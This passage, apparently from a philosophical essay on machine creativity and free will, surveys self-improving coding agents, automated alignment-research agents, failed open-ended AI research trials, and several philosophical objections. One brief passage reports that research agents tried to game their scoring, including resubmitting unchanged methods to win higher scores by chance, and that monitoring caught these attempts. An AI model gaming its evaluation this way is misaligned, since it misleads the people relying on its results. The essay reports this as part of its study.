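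After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included better editing tools and a form of peer review, which is an epistemic method. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues stopped the agents that make changes from improving, and when they removed the archive.

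The machine did not change its underlying language model or its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A critic could say that the programmers invented the method of inventing and the machine only used it, though people do not design their own brains either. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including one that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do.

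### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave research agents a task that specialists normally do. The agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 and had to invent ways to train ten faults out of smaller language models. One fault was sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

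Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote up each method before seeing its results, tried it with about half an hour of training, and shared what they learned. Altogether they produced 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also scored higher than no training did on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

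Most of the agents' methods were not very original. For sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same approach, which built on a paper from 2023. When a language model had to approve each idea as new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In open-ended tests, the more novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

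Like Eurisko, the agents sometimes tried to cheat. Monitoring caught 39 attempts, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Two rejected papers

All these systems had a score to improve, but in much research, part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent that also used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, 3,000 dollars to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

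The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering and began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by making their claims more cautious, although they needed to start again. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

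Two papers are a small sample. The judges knew a machine had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the results were bad enough that these biases probably made little difference, and the results count against any claim that current programs can do everything a researcher does.

The agents' failures are weaker evidence for free will. The agents abandoned approaches too readily at first, then stayed too long with weak ones. This counts against a libertarian who might say that abandoning a failed approach takes freedom, and that the agents failed because they lacked it. The problem seems to be poor judgement about when to stop, which people have too. It would support the libertarian only if no better training or program could improve that judgement.

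### Is there a recipe for discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper held in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that there is no logical method of having new ideas. In his view, logic can help scientists test a theory, but how someone thought of it is a question for psychology. Carl Hempel similarly argued in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) that no general rules lead mechanically from data to theories, because theories use concepts, such as the electron, that do not appear in the data and that scientists have to invent.

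Both were right that no rule guarantees a good theory, but people have no such rule either. A program can guess and test, which is roughly what Popper recommended to scientists. The lack of a logic of discovery also doesn't mean that psychological processes can't be computed. Hempel's point about new concepts is harder to answer, but AM began with sets and arrived at primes, so a program can form concepts that nobody put into it. Mathematicians already knew those concepts, however, and forming a new one as fruitful as that of the electron is a much greater achievement.

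### Uses that nobody could list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that living things can notice opportunities that no algorithm could have listed beforehand. Kauffman's frequent example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. There seems to be no complete list of its uses. The three conclude that a program confined to possibilities defined in advance can never match an organism.

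In one sense, a program can easily list the uses of a screwdriver. It can print every possible English text in order of length, and some of these will describe the screwdriver's uses, including ones nobody has thought of. It cannot pick out all the useful texts in advance, but neither can people. Someone who needs to hold a door open only has to notice that the screwdriver would do. A robot that tries nearby objects could discover this without anyone having programmed it to use a screwdriver as a doorstop.

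The argument is stronger against current systems. A wedged door matters to the person who wants it open, whereas AlphaEvolve usually gets its goal from a user. Roli and his co-authors think that only organisms have goals of their own. That may be true of today's machines, but it doesn't explain why a program that simulated an organism, including its needs, would fail to notice what the organism notices. Kauffman has argued elsewhere that no laws determine how living things evolve. If he means that even probabilities don't apply, he is denying premise 2 of the simulation argument, and the screwdriver example alone cannot establish that denial.

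### Too hard to learn

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a mathematical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal learning methods and as many samples of human behaviour as she can use in a reasonable time. Her program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance would. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no practical procedure for producing such a program can always succeed, because the work required grows too quickly for any computer as situations become more complicated.

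This is an objection to the second step of the copying argument, where a program learns a skill from examples. It does not show that the finished program is impossible, and van Rooij and her colleagues accept that one might exist in principle. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy says that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are related. A procedure may be unable to learn every possible pattern of behaviour, but actual human behaviour has regularities that make it easier to learn. Children learn many human skills from a limited number of examples, though evolution has given them a head start.

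### Leaving an endless loop

The philosopher Angus Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, thinks it takes free will to act on "meta-insight", his term for the ability to see where instructions lead. His example is the index of a colleague's book, which says "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader soon notices the joke and stops, whereas a program that followed the entries would go on until something outside it intervened.

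A short program can escape from this index by keeping a list of the entries it has looked up and stopping when an entry sends it to one already on the list. A time limit would catch many loops that never repeat exactly. No program can recognise every endless loop, because of the halting problem, but Menuge accepts that people cannot either.

He replies that if M is a program stuck in a loop and E is an error-handler that rescues it, M and E together are a different machine. M still has not noticed the loop, and the new machine may have loops of its own. He says a conscious person can notice the loop without any extra part and remain the same person.

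But a programmer can include the list of entries from the start, so that a single machine leaves the loop without outside help. Minsky thought programs could similarly examine their own workings if they kept records of what they had done. Menuge answers that such a machine, unlike a conscious mind, is made of separable parts. That may be an important difference, but the machine still stops reading the index, as a person does.

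Menuge also cites a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients deliberately turn to another activity when they feel the urge to repeat a pointless task. Brain scans showed changes after ten weeks, which is good evidence that effort can change a brain but does not show that the effort came from outside the brain. Menuge's main reason for thinking it did is that no physical description implies consciousness, which is a point about experience.

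Finally, he argues that machines can only recombine what people have already made, while people can create something radically new. But Karatsuba's method was itself only a new combination of the addition, subtraction and multiplication taught in school. A program could test any proposed method of this kind on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Levin's search would eventually find one that uses three small multiplications, without any examples of human work.
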